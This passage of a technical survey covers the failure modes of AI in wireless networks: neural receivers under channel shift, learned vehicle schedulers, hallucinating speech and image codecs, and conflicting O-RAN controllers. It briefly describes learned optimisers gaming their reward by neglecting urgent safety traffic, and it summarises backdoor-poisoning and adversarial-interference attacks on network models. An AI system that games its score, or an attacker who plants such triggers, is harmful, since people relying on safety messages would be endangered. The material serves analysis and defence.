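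Smaller changes did less harm. In a separate test, adding 50 nanoseconds had no measurable effect, adding 150 raised the bit error rate to about 0.2 percent, and adding 250 raised it to 1 percent. Changes in the user's speed had a similar effect, with error rates of up to 0.7 percent at the highest speed. This receiver got worse gradually, while Elnashar's failed completely after a single change of setting. Two studies are not enough to establish a rule, but a gradual physical change may well harm a network less than a change in signal format.

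Obeed and Jian also measured the receiver's confidence. Its log-likelihood ratios were about right on familiar channels but nearly 50 percent too large after the shift, so a bit whose correct odds were about 7 to 1 was given odds of about 20 to 1. The decoder gives more weight to confident bits, so it corrects them less readily when they are wrong.

Continuing to train the receiver while it operated helped a great deal. Obeed and Jian scattered known symbols through each transmission, hid some of them from the network and tested it on those. After a jump of 250 nanoseconds, the bit error rate fell back below 0.1 percent in about half a second. The factory's stop panel sends more than 50 messages in that time, so the robot would probably have stopped long before the receiver recovered.

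Continued training can also make a receiver worse. A popular method treats the decoder's output as correct and trains the receiver to match it, so it needs no extra known symbols. At 10 dB and above, with a strong error-correcting code, this worked slightly better than training on known symbols because it supplied about twelve times as many examples. Below 8 dB, the decoder made mistakes, and the receiver learned from them and then gave the decoder worse input. The bit error rate climbed to about 50 percent, the same as guessing. With a weaker code, it stayed above 40 percent even at 12 dB. A receiver that had not adapted did much better.

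That collapse is a little puzzling, because Obeed and Jian discarded blocks that failed an integrity check, which should have removed most of the wrong examples. The method is still risky in general, because it depends on the receiver working well but is most needed when the receiver is working badly. Even the safer method added about one bit error in 10,000 when the channel was stable, so Obeed and Jian recommend updating only after a detected change.

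Choosing a better network may not help much on channels that differ from those in training. *Ultra-CAN* (2026) tested two designs for a drone link on four channel models absent from training. One design made about 25 percent fewer bit errors than the other on the familiar link, but only 3 to 7 percent fewer on the four new models, where both got 31 to 38 percent of bits wrong.

### When a model moves to a new place

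Channel predictors and the models that compress channel reports have a similar problem. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML for Mobile Networks*, compared four compression models on two simulated scenes, an indoor conference room and an outdoor street crossing. The measure is the energy of the reconstruction error as a share of the channel's own energy. These are the results when the models compressed reports to a quarter of their size:

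| Trained on | Tested on | Error, across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Conference room | Conference room | 0.1% to 1% |
| Conference room | Street | 13% to 26% |
| Conference room, then fine-tuned on the street | Street | 0.3% to 0.8% |

Both scenes came from the same simulator, which traces individual radio paths through each scene. Gao and colleagues also tested models on channels from a second simulator, which draws them from statistical distributions. The models failed without retraining, but fine-tuning recovered most of the lost performance. This is a problem for anyone relying on simulated training data, since a real site will differ from both simulators.

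*A 3GPP-Compliant Benchmark Dataset for RIS-Aided Beyond 5G Networks* (2026) evaluates models for networks with panels that redirect radio waves. Its tests included changed simulated conditions, bursts of interference and real measurements. Every model performed worse under these shifts, especially on the real measurements, and more complex models did not reliably do better.

Good transfer is possible, though. *Temporal Channel Estimation for Generalized CSI Feedback* (2026) describes a compression model that first aligns the arrival times of the radio paths, so that the network has fewer site-specific details to handle. Trained on a factory channel and tested on an outdoor street, it had an error of about 0.002 percent. Another version, trained on a large outdoor cell and tested in an office, had an error of 0.2 percent, still well below the 13 to 26 percent that Gao and colleagues found.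 The data and measures differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that poor transfer is partly a design choice, since building known physics into a model leaves less for it to learn wrongly.

The strength of a transfer claim also depends on what the test changed from training. The survey *Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) describes WiFo, a channel predictor pretrained on 16 simulated datasets and applied to new configurations without further training. These configurations reused simulated data from pretraining, so the survey counts them as only a partial shift. A related model for channel reports also performed well on real measurements.

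A bad channel prediction is harder to notice than a bad receiver output. The report carrying the prediction passes its CRC, but the base station then aims its antennas in a poor direction or sends data at too high a rate. The only visible symptom is a weaker link, which could have many causes. *Cognitive Digital Twins for Self-Aware Channel Estimation* (2026) explains that the error is the difference between the estimated channel and the true one, which is unknown in service. An operator can therefore only watch for indirect signs, such as a change in the statistics of the received pilots.

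### A scheduler that learned one stretch of traffic

Schedulers face shifts in traffic as well as in radio conditions. Jiang and Gu (2026), in *Mode 0*, simulated ten vehicles on a highway that broadcast directly to each other over five shared subchannels. Five vehicles sent a safety message every 100 milliseconds, and the other five sent ordinary data at the same rate. If two nearby vehicles pick the same subchannel, their messages interfere.

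Jiang and Gu compared three ways of choosing subchannels for vehicles. In the standard method, each vehicle listens for subchannels that others have reserved and picks from the rest. In the learned method, each vehicle has its own small neural network, trained by trial and error over 5,000 episodes of 20 seconds. The third method involves no learning. Every 100 milliseconds, a roadside coordinator takes the vehicles' positions, predicts the interference with a formula and assigns the subchannels.

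Every training episode replayed the same traffic, but the radio fading changed. Jiang and Gu tested the trained networks on 100 traffic patterns with new driver behaviour and another 100 with new arrival times. The table shows the share of safety messages delivered.

| Method | Training traffic | New driver behaviour | New arrival times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, one network per vehicle | 94.0% | 92.9% | 88.6% |
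| Standard | 89.7% | 92.1% | 88.9% |
| Coordinator without learning | 99.3% | not tested | 98.6% |

The learned method lost its advantage on new traffic. With new driver behaviour, this was mostly because the standard method performed better than it had on the training traffic. With new arrival times, the learned method's performance fell by more than five percentage points.

Jiang and Gu found that the networks still kept the five safety vehicles on separate subchannels when vehicles arrived at random. In training, the networks had also learned to pair each safety vehicle with a distant data vehicle, which worked because the vehicles always drove in the same long, regular line. Random arrivals broke up that line, so some of the paired vehicles were now close together. The worst-served safety vehicle had 61 percent of its messages delivered, down from 82 percent. The longest gap without a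 delivery grew on average from about 0.4 seconds to 1.8 seconds, long enough for a vehicle at 100 kilometres per hour to travel 50 metres.

With only four vehicles on the five subchannels, the learned method delivered more than 99.9 percent of safety messages on new traffic, compared with about 98 percent for the standard method. The shift to new traffic hurt the learned method's performance when spectrum was scarce, which is when good scheduling matters most.

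The coordinator kept its lead on average but did not meet every target. Jiang and Gu wanted at least 95 percent delivery even in the worst 5 percent of intervals. The coordinator achieved 97.6 percent on the training traffic but 92.2 percent with new arrivals. It also delivered only 66 percent of ordinary data on the training traffic, compared with 96 percent for the learned method. When the coordinator failed altogether, the vehicles went back to the standard method and safety delivery fell to about 89 percent.

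The simulation is heavily idealised, and Jiang and Gu acknowledge that on balance this favours the learned method and the coordinator. The highway is straight and one-way, with a clear line of sight between vehicles. A message counts as delivered if the nearest simulated vehicle receives it, even if others miss it. Vehicles never resend messages, and the coordinator's instructions use no spectrum. The learned networks get exact feedback on every delivery, which real broadcasts do not provide. The standard method also has some advantages, including perfect sensing and strictly regular messages. The comparison did not include scheduling by a base station, which the hypothetical factory uses.

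The comparison between learning and rules is idealised, because the rule-based coordinator predicts interference with the same path-loss formula that the simulator uses to calculate it. On a real road, with trucks blocking signals and echoes from bridges, the formula would be less accurate and its lead probably smaller. The experiment is good evidence that training on one traffic pattern is not enough, but weaker evidence that a rule-based coordinator would do nearly as well outside the simulator.

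### Failures of training itself

Some of the failures in the same study needed no shift at all. Jiang and Gu also trained a version in which all five safety vehicles shared one network. It delivered only 62 percent of safety messages on its own training traffic. If five vehicles choose among five subchannels at random, the chance that a given vehicle shares with at least one of the other four is

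1 − (4/5)⁴ ≈ 0.59

and the measured rate was also 59 percent. After 5,000 episodes, the vehicles were no better at avoiding each other than if they had rolled dice. Ordinary testing would expose a failure this large.

A subtler failure appeared when Jiang and Gu added two subchannels, so that the safety vehicles could have had five to themselves. The individually trained networks put three of the data vehicles on safety subchannels in every run. They delivered 97.3 percent of safety messages and 98 percent of ordinary data, compared with almost 100 percent and 68 percent under a fixed rule that reserved five subchannels for safety. The training score gave more weight to safety but counted both kinds of traffic, so a large gain in ordinary data outweighed a small loss in safety messages. If safety must always come first, a weighted score is the wrong way to express that requirement, and a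 fixed reservation is simpler and easier to check.

### Interference and training data chosen to do harm

The failures described so far are accidental, but an attacker can search for the worst possible shift and produce it deliberately. This undermines the usual safety calculation, which gives little weight to rare bad inputs, because an attacker can repeat a rare input at will.

In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026) simulated deliberate interference against two neural receivers. The standard attack works backwards through the receiver's calculations to find the small changes to the signal that do the most harm. At low and moderate power, it did little more harm than random noise of the same strength, so a tester might have concluded that the receivers were robust.

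The receivers were vulnerable, but the standard attack failed to show it. The error-correcting decoder hardly responds to small changes once it is confident, so the gradients used to design the interference were almost zero. When Saini and colleagues targeted the receiver's output before most of the decoding, block error rates were 10 to 10,000 times higher at the same interference power. Both receivers showed the same pattern, although one had over seven times as many parameters. A security test that tries only the standard attack can therefore make a vulnerable receiver look secure.

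This is not yet a practical attack. The strongest version assumes that the attacker knows the receiver's weights and the exact state of the channel. It also adds the interference directly at the antennas, perfectly synchronized with the signal, whereas a real jammer's signal has to travel through the air to reach them. Saini and colleagues describe their result as a weakness of the receiver model, not as a feasible over-the-air attack.

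An attacker can also poison the training data by altering some of the examples so that the model learns to react to a hidden trigger. This is often called a backdoor. The model works normally without the trigger, so an ordinary test set does not reveal the backdoor. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) considers an attacker who poisons learned network controllers by changing some of the measurements and rewards they learn from. In service, a particular pattern in the network's performance figures would then trigger the action the attacker chose.

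The trigger can also be a radio signal. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) describes an attack on a model that identifies how a signal encodes its bits, in which the trigger is distortion from the transmitter's own amplifier. In *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (2026), the trigger is a waveform sent over the air to a learned decoder. This second attack succeeded over a broad range of trigger strengths and shares of poisoned examples, and became less effective as either fell.

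Poisoning requires some influence over the training data. For a model trained once in a company's laboratory, that probably means an insider or a compromised supplier. A receiver that keeps learning from signals on site is more exposed, since anyone with a transmitter can add to its training data. Known pilot symbols give some protection because the attacker can change the received signals but not the correct answers paired with them.

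### What conventional components have in common with learned ones

Conventional components share more of these failures than research on neural receivers might suggest. A strong enough jammer defeats any receiver, and outdated channel reports mislead any scheduler. A conventional receiver that underestimates the noise will also produce overconfident likelihood ratios. Older adaptive equalisers can also get steadily worse by learning from their own mistakes, because they adjust themselves using the bits they have just decided on.

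Conventional designs also fail when their assumptions don't hold, as the receiver in Elnashar's 500 Hz scenario did. But an engineer can calculate from the pilot spacing roughly when straight-line interpolation will stop working, and write a speed limit into the specification. No comparable calculation would have predicted that a third pilot symbol would disable the neural receiver. Its limits have to be found by testing, which reveals only the failures that occur under the conditions someone thought to test.

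From outside, the pilot failure resembles an ordinary software bug. A programmer could easily make a mistake that affects only slots with three pilot symbols, but could then correct the faulty lines and show that the rest of the code is unchanged. Retraining the network on slots with three pilots would probably fix the fault too, but it could change every weight, and the earlier test results would then be for a different receiver. Backdoors can also be hidden in conventional software, but there a reviewer can at least read the malicious code.

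## What if a model reconstructs the message itself?

The main new risk of semantic communication is that a codec which rebuilds the content can deliver a false message that passes every check. When learned receivers and schedulers fail, they mostly delay or lose messages instead.

### Why an intact message can be false

Conventional digital communication is meant to deliver the exact bits the sender put in. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a semantic system as having three parts: an encoder that turns the original into a compact representation, a decoder that rebuilds the content from it, and knowledge that both sides share. A generative decoder also creates details that the representation does not contain, and *Semantic Communications* (2026) warns that these details may not have been in the original.

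*Robust Transmission of Punctured Text with Large Language Model-based Recovery* (2025) describes a system that sends selected characters of a text and uses a language model to fill in the others. If the sender drops one letter and transmits "st_p", the model could fill in "stop" or "step", and either would look like a normal message.

A CRC calculated over "st_p" confirms only that those characters arrived intact. For text, the sender could calculate the CRC over the full word and have the receiver check it after reconstruction, which would expose "step" as wrong. For images or speech, that check would always fail because a lossy codec never reproduces the original bit for bit, so the CRC can protect only the compact representation. Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual measures of link quality can stay within acceptable limits while the meaning is wrong.

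### Speech codecs that change words

In *From Hallucination to Articulation*, Yi and Kim (2026) studied an error they call phoneme hallucination, in which a speech codec replaces one sound with another that is just as clear. It occurs when the code is too short to specify every sound and the decoder produces a plausible one instead of noise. They built a codec that runs at 187.5 bits per second and trained it on recordings of a single speaker. Two speech recognisers got 1.0 and 1.7 percent of words wrong when transcribing the original recordings, but 3.0 and 8.8 percent when transcribing the codec's output.

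Yi and Kim then trained the codec further, penalising output that a speech recogniser scored as a poor match for the original words. The error rates fell to 1.5 and 4.6 percent. A version trained with a more common method had error rates more than twice as high, yet eleven audio experts rated the two about equally similar to the original recordings. A test of overall sound quality would therefore have missed most of the difference.

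*Optimising Neural Speech Codecs for 200bps Communication using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same mismatch across a wider range of codecs. The paper tested its own design, ClariCodec, and eight others on audiobook recordings. The table shows some results for the harder recordings. An automatic tool estimated how natural the speech would sound to listeners, on a scale from 1 to 5.

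| Codec | Bits per second | Naturalness | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original recording) | – | 3.50 | 2.8% |
| SAC | 525 | 3.90 | 4.2% |
| StableCodec | 400 | 3.93 | 14.4% |
| SemantiCodec | 312.5 | 2.41 | 40.2% |
| LSCodec | 250 | 3.38 | 24.5% |
| ClariCodec | 200 | 3.61 | 8.9% |

StableCodec's output scored higher for naturalness than the original recordings, but a speech recogniser got about one word in seven wrong. ClariCodec made fewer errors with half as many bits, so bit rate alone does not determine accuracy. Training also affects it, and Wang and colleagues trained ClariCodec's encoder by rewarding output that a speech recogniser transcribed correctly.

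These studies show that neural codecs change words, but neither tested an older codec at the same bit rate, so they don't show whether neural codecs change more words. Yi and Kim note that traditional codecs can also carry intelligible speech below 1,000 bits per second, with poorer sound. Poor sound at least makes errors easier to notice, since a dispatcher who hears a garbled house number will ask the caller to repeat it but has no reason to question a wrong one that sounds clear.

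The same risk applies when a model fills gaps left by the network. *Large Speech Model Enabled Semantic Communication* (2025) describes a receiver that uses a large speech model to predict the contents of lost packets. Ordinary conversation is predictable enough for this to be useful, but if a lost packet contained a house number, the model can only guess it.

### Images that gain or lose objects

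Hofer and Böhme (2024) document the clearest image errors in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*. They ran standard test photographs through five neural codecs and inspected the reconstructions of 552 images by hand. In one, the number 2264-7668 became 2254-7664, and both human readers and Google's text-recognition software easily read the wrong digits. A conventional JPEG file of the same size made the digits hard to read, which would have discouraged anyone from relying on them.

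Several of the other errors would matter on a road. One reconstruction lost a car's brake lights, another removed the people from a park, and a third turned the arrows on a traffic light into plain round lights, which usually permit travel in any direction. Hofer and Böhme found errors with all five codecs, mostly in small details. They were looking for examples and did not estimate how common such errors are, and the codecs they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

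Newer codecs may make false images harder to spot. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates*, tested their design on 30,000 photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. A vision-language model gave each reconstruction two scores out of 100, one for how recognisable its content was and one for how well it matched the original. As the researchers cut the number of bits, the recognisability score stayed at about 87 while the match score fell from 61.5 to 17.2.

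In the most extreme case, their codec described a photograph in 16 bits, enough for at most 65,536 different messages. The decoder still produced a natural-looking scene, but running it again with different random noise could change what the objects were. Earlier codecs produced deformed objects when they had too few bits. Zhang and colleagues regard this change as an improvement, which it surely is for entertainment, but it would deprive a remote driver of a useful warning that the picture is unreliable.

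Errors of this kind also appear in tests of complete semantic communication systems. In *Retrieval-augmented Generation for GenAI-enabled Semantic Communications* (2024), one reconstruction of a lakeside photograph showed trees where there had been people on a bridge. The proposed remedy, giving the model related images and text as guidance, improved similarity to the original. But stored pictures can help only with things that stay the same, such as the bridge, not the people currently on it.

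### Predicting what the network did not deliver

In remote control, a model may have to replace data that has not arrived. Groshev, Martín-Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *FoReCo*, tested this on a real robot arm that expected a movement command over Wi-Fi every 20 milliseconds. When a command was late or lost, a small trained model predicted it from earlier commands and passed the prediction to the robot's driver software as if the command had arrived on time. In a 30-second run with a radio jammer, the arm deviated from its intended path by an average of 8.7 millimetres with the model, compared with 18.9 millimetres when it repeated the last command, as it normally would.

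This is good evidence that prediction can help with short gaps in repetitive work. But the arm drifted further off course as losses continued, because each prediction built on earlier ones. The tests covered only pick-and-place movements, in which the next command usually resembles the previous few. An emergency stop suddenly breaks that pattern, so a model trained on routine movements would probably predict more movement.

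The prediction also hides the loss from the driver software. In the hypothetical factory, this would be acceptable for movement commands as long as the stop function had its own timeout that only genuine messages could reset. If predicted messages could also reset it, the robot might keep moving after losing its link to the panel.

Predicted video for remote driving is much less mature. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, tested whether five public video models could show a driver the present scene when the latest picture received was out of date. In a driving simulator, the models predicted the next eight frames, or about half a second. They took 1.3 to 3.9 seconds per frame, but real-time use allowed only 0.067 seconds. The fastest model was also among the least accurate and drifted towards a generic scene.

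Khalil and Kwon used the models without further training or optimisation, so purpose-built ones would probably do better. They did not test human drivers or compare the predictions with showing the last frame, so their results do not show whether predicted video would make remote driving safer or more dangerous.

Even a better model would have no information about a vehicle or pedestrian that enters the scene while the link is down. *Multi-Agent Video Prediction* (2026) calls this limit "novel-object blindness". A frozen picture doesn't show the new vehicle or pedestrian either, but the driver can see that it is frozen.

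These studies found changed words, altered digits and missing people in reconstructed messages, but none linked an accident to a false reconstruction, and only the robot-arm test used a physical machine. Harm from a dispatcher or remote driver acting on such errors is a reasonable prediction, but it has not been demonstrated.

### A plausible proposal is not evidence

A message may not justify an action even if its meaning arrives intact. *The Verification Gap in Networked Physical AI* (Saruwatari, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot approaching an aisle that it cannot see into. A second robot, which has a camera, sends it the message "The aisle appears clear. Proposal: Proceed." The first robot interprets the proposal correctly but has no proof that the aisle is clear. Saruwatari calls this mismatch the verification gap.

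To close it, the application specifies in advance what evidence the action requires. In this case, the action requires two records, one from a camera showing a clear aisle and one from radio sensing showing no movement. Each record includes its source, measurement time, validity period, uncertainty and the proposal it concerns. Software discards invalid records and checks the rest for conflicts before checking whether the set is complete.

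| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Both records are valid and support the proposal | Accept |
| The radio record is missing | Abstain |
| The camera record expires before the decision | Abstain |
| A record refers to an earlier route | Abstain |
| A valid record shows movement in the aisle | Reject |

Accepting the evidence does not authorise a robot to move. The application also specifies who may make the decision, and a robot that holds both records but lacks that authority must pass them on or abstain. Even after an authorised decision, a separate safety control can stop the robot, for instance if a new obstacle appears.

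Freshness requirements can be hard to meet. In Saruwatari's baseline model, the camera record is 20 milliseconds old at the start and expires at 35 milliseconds. Processing takes 10 milliseconds, which leaves 5 for the network. The private 5G network that Beuster and colleagues tested had an average delay of 15 milliseconds, even without its safety layer. A real warehouse could probably allow more time, since a person walks only about 5 centimetres in 35 milliseconds.

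Saruwatari tested the idea in a computer model, not on physical robots. The model has two robots, and each robot's observation of each of the two records can be missing, invalid, supporting or conflicting. Each of the two claims can be true or false, and messages in each direction can get through or fail, which gives 4⁴ × 2² × 2² = 4,096 synthetic states. The software passed all 11 checks of its rules, which shows that it follows them but not that the rules would keep anyone safe.

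In the model, when a robot decided on its own proposal, its records alone were never enough to meet the error limit, so it also needed evidence from the other robot. That limit allowed up to 0.75 percent of accepted proposals to rest on a false claim. This rate is acceptable for comparing ways of sending evidence but far too high for a safety function.

The framework also depends on the records being true. If a generative codec removed a person from the camera image, the record could be fresh and correctly labelled but still false. The evidence requirements would have to exclude reconstructed images or accept them only with further proof.

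### The case for reconstruction

The best argument for these systems is that without them there may be no message at all. Wang and colleagues designed ClariCodec for satellite and underwater links that may carry only a few hundred bits per second. At 200 bits per second, ten seconds of speech fits into 250 bytes. The design is not yet suitable for live conversation because it needs to process later speech before it can encode earlier speech.

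*Generative AI for Multimedia Communication* (2025) makes a similar case for regions with little infrastructure and for network outages. A trapped hiker whose call gets through with one word in eleven wrong is much better off than one with no connection. The people on the call can also repeat and confirm what matters. This works best if they always read back locations and numbers, because an incorrect one may sound perfectly clear.

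Conventional compression also has dangers. *SEG-JPEG* (2026) warns that a remote operator viewing a heavily compressed picture over a slow link may fail to notice a pedestrian. The proposed system keeps the JPEG picture and uses computer vision to add information about what the scene contains. This seems safer than letting a model redraw the whole scene, although a wrong label could still mislead the operator.

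### Keeping the meaning intact

The simplest remedy is to send critical information exactly. The traffic-sign codec in Farhadi and colleagues' example rebuilds a picture, but the speed limit fits in one byte, which a CRC can protect. The first car could still misread the sign, but the communication system would not add an error. Stop commands, house numbers and map coordinates are also short enough to send in full.

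Language models can help with exact delivery too, if the system also uses what the radio received. *CL-SEC* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger of relying on context alone with a damaged sentence in which a language model restores "corrupted" as "encrypted". The paper's system keeps the words that the radio decoder recovers with high confidence. For the others, it combines the decoder's probabilities with those from the language model. This makes word-for-word recovery more likely, but the system considers only words in its vocabulary, so it could not correctly recover a call sign or part number outside it.

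Details that nobody knew would matter are harder to protect. Hofer and Böhme describe a photograph that helped police identify a suspect in the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, even though the relevant part covered only 0.2 percent of the pixels. They suggest checking for errors at the sender, where the original is still available, and using more bits for the areas at risk. A detector could do this for people and number plates, but it would protect only the kinds of object it was built to find.

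A second remedy is to attach uncertainty to the reconstruction. *Semantic Communication for Non-Terrestrial Networks* (2026), a survey of satellite and aerial links, proposes marking which regions of an image are reliable and which the decoder produced with low confidence. These confidence estimates have to be calibrated, so that regions marked as 90 percent reliable are right about 90 percent of the time. Only one work in the survey reported calibrated uncertainty, and in a different context. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for putting error bounds on a model's output, is one possible approach. However, a decoder may be most confident when it is wrong, as the neural receiver in Obeed and Jian's tests was on unfamiliar channels.

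The receiver can also check the meaning as messages arrive. The same survey suggests sending a short digest of facts that the reconstruction must satisfy. If the sender counted three people and the rebuilt image contains two, the receiver could reject it and request a better version. The digest is small enough to send exactly, so it can provide part of the check that the CRC can't. But it catches only errors in the listed facts, and it depends on the sender having counted correctly.

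The last proposal is to certify a system for stated conditions. For example, a certificate might set a limit on how often the decoder leaves a person out of its reconstruction when the signal is above a given strength and the vehicle is below a given speed. Zhang, Liang and colleagues list certification at deployment as an open challenge.

As well as the channel conditions, the certificate would have to state what the system may carry, such as which kinds of object, how small they can be and in what light. Compression alone, without any radio link, caused the altered digits and missing brake lights in Hofer and Böhme's study and the changed words in the speech tests, so a perfect channel would not have prevented them. Specifying what the system may carry is feasible for a fixed set of traffic signs but much harder for an open street.

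## What can go wrong when AI runs the network?

When AI manages a network, one bad decision about power, priority, routing or software can affect many sites at once. Engineers can undo most bad settings before anyone comes to harm. The most dangerous settings block rare, urgent messages while everything else appears to work.

### What the software controls

Most AI management today uses closed-loop optimisers, which continually measure the network and adjust it. Typical tasks include balancing load between cells, saving energy and dividing capacity among "slices", which are shares of the network reserved for one kind of traffic. The factory could give its stop messages their own slice. *Towards AI-Native RAN* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a China Mobile trial with more than 5,000 base stations that improved average delay, energy use and fault diagnosis.

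Open RAN is an industry design that lets operators mix equipment and software from different suppliers. It runs these optimisers as apps on a central controller. Its xApps act every 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and its rApps act more slowly. An operator might use one company's app to save energy and another's to speed up downloads, even though the companies never tested them together.

Language-model agents are newer. *AI Reasoning for Wireless Communications and Networking* (Luo, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an agent could break down an operator's general goal into specific configuration steps, then either propose them to an engineer or carry them out itself.

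### Two controllers with opposite goals

*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) tested two competing apps on a testbed, first separately and then together. Running alone, the app that maximised throughput delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second, and the app that saved energy used only about 5 of the 50 available blocks of spectrum. When both ran together, they kept overriding each other. Throughput fell to about half of what the first app delivered alone, yet the network used more spectrum than it did under the second app alone, so neither app met its goal. Even when apps had similar goals, running them together reduced users' throughput by up to 16 percent.

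*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of test over the air with three Samsung phones. Two apps divided capacity between a priority slice and an ordinary one every 10 seconds. The first gave the priority slice a share of capacity halfway between its share of the phones and an equal split. The second always split capacity equally.

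With one phone in each slice, both apps chose a 50–50 split and the network was stable. When a third phone joined the priority slice, the first app wanted to give that slice

(2/3 + 1/2) / 2 = 7/12

of the capacity, or about 58 percent, while the second still wanted 50. Throughput began to swing, and in one run a phone's speed repeatedly more than doubled and fell back. The standard deviation averaged 2.96 megabits per second over ten runs. It dropped to 0.65 when the controller always rejected the second app's conflicting decisions, although mean throughput barely changed. An engineer who looked only at the mean would have missed the problem, as would one who tested with only two phones.

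Both of these apps were simple formulas, so conflicts can happen without AI. But anyone who reads the two formulas can work out when they will conflict, which is much harder with two trained networks.

When two apps set the same parameter, the latest instruction applies until the next one arrives. In *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026), this leads to a simple estimate of each app's influence. If app i acts every τᵢ seconds, its weight is

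wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / Σ(1/τⱼ)

with the sum running over all the apps. An energy-saving app that acts every 2 seconds therefore has a weight of 5/6 against a throughput app that acts every 10. Experiments matched the throughput predictions closely, though the predictions for spectrum use were less accurate. The formula contains no term for importance, so a minor app can overrule one that protects urgent traffic just by acting more often.

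Conflicts between apps are easy to detect when both set the same parameter, but harder when they control different things. For instance, one app may hand phones over to a cell that another then switches off to save energy. The O-RAN Alliance, which writes Open RAN's specifications, calls a conflict "implicit" when nobody can observe the link between the two settings in advance.

Fixed priorities resolve many conflicts but also block harmless changes. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) proposes a more selective method for cases where one app wants to raise a base station's power and another wants to lower it. The controller predicts the weakest signal any phone will receive, with a margin of error. It allows the power cut if even the low end of that range is acceptable, blocks or reduces the cut if even the high end is not, and otherwise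 waits briefly for new measurements. In simulation, this reduced unnecessary interventions by 30 percent.

The method's statistical guarantee is not strict enough for safety. Wadud and colleagues give the example of a 5 percent error tolerance, under which the signal could fall below the limit after as many as one in 20 conflicts. At two decisions a second, a cell in constant conflict could have six such errors a minute.

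### When a good average hides missed deadlines

Safety messages usually make up a tiny share of traffic. If they are 0.1 percent of all messages, an optimiser that loses them all lowers the average delivery rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The average would still rise if the freed capacity improved ordinary delivery by slightly more than that.

Designers usually try to prevent this by giving urgent traffic more weight. In *REAL* (2025), for example, the score that the optimiser maximises is

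R = α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + α₃r₃

where each r measures how well the network serves one slice and each α is a weight that the designer chooses. As in Jiang and Gu's vehicle tests, a large weight makes neglect of urgent traffic expensive but does not forbid it.

*Risk-Aware Safe Hierarchical Learning for Robust eMBB-URLLC Resource Allocation in O-RAN* (Hussain, Gurer and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off in a simulated cell with six users of urgent traffic and eight broadband users. Urgent packets had to arrive within 5 milliseconds, and the target was to miss no more than 5 percent of deadlines.

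| Method | Urgent deadlines missed | Missed for the worst-served urgent user | Total broadband throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with a safety layer | 1.4% | 4.8% | 26.2 Mbps |
| Learned, two-timescale slicing | 7.0% | 11.6% | 29.8 Mbps |
| Learned, joint DRL | 30.1% | 89.7% | 8.8 Mbps |
| Fixed proportional-fair scheduler | 3.7% | 7.6% | 23.9 Mbps |

The method with the highest throughput missed the deadline target. Joint DRL, which was designed to maximize total broadband throughput and ignored waiting messages, did badly on both throughput and deadlines, and failed one urgent user almost completely. Hussain and colleagues had to adapt the rival methods to their simulation, so the ranking of the methods is less reliable than the trade-off between throughput and meeting deadlines.

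The safety layer is a conventional check that runs every 10 milliseconds. It estimates whether each urgent user will have enough capacity under pessimistic assumptions. If one won't, it moves up to two blocks of spectrum from broadband. In separate tests, switching this layer off raised broadband throughput by 9 percent but increased missed deadlines from 2.6 to 7.1 percent.

The layer is weakest when urgent traffic suddenly increases. Its upper estimate covered the demand of every urgent user in 91 percent of intervals overall, but in only 72 percent at the start of a burst. An emergency is likely to cause such a burst. A 5 percent target is also far too loose for a stop function. The simulation did not include decoding errors.

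Fixed rules can be less safe than learned methods. In the simulations in *SlicePlanner* (2026), a fixed division of capacity missed the latency target for urgent traffic 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 13.4 percent for a learned method. A fixed reservation protects urgent messages only if it is large enough for the worst burst, and that capacity then sits idle most of the time.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this problem as reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the intended task. It advises engineers to record the real task metrics separately from the training score. For a network with safety traffic, those metrics should include the service received by the worst-served urgent user, since a good average can hide a user who gets almost no service.

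### A language model that writes the rules

A language model is too slow to schedule individual messages, but it can write the rules for a faster program. In *Agentic-V2X*, Papanikolaou-Ntais, Kaloxylos and Kanavos (2026) tested this in a simulated city cell. The traffic included video from remotely driven vehicles, with a 20-millisecond deadline. Every 10 seconds, a small language model wrote a policy that set priorities and limits for each service. A validator checked the policy, and a conventional controller then applied it, adjusting the scheduler every 100 milliseconds.

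All 210 policies passed validation. The table shows how much critical traffic arrived on time, averaged over seven runs at each level of traffic.

| Vehicles | Conventional scheduler | Language-model policies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95.1% | 84.4% |
| 25 | 70.2% | 62.1% |
| 30 | 59.8% | 65.4% |

The language model did worse at light load and better at heavy load, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The pattern across runs is more worrying than the averages. With 20 vehicles, the language model beat the conventional scheduler in five of the seven runs, yet its mean was 10.8 percentage points lower, so it must have fallen behind by at least 75 points combined in the other two. A system that usually does slightly better and occasionally does much worse is a poor choice for remote driving, although seven runs are too few to show how often this would happen.

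The validator could not prevent these failures because it checked only whether a policy had the right format and stayed within limits, not whether it suited the traffic. The simulation also left out the time the model took to write each policy, which averaged 8.4 seconds and reached 16.8. In a live network, some policies would therefore have arrived after the next one was due.

### A network change that blocked emergency calls

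These failures of automated control occurred in simulations and on testbeds. The Optus outage of September 2025 followed a change to a real network and affected people in danger. Its official cause was human error.

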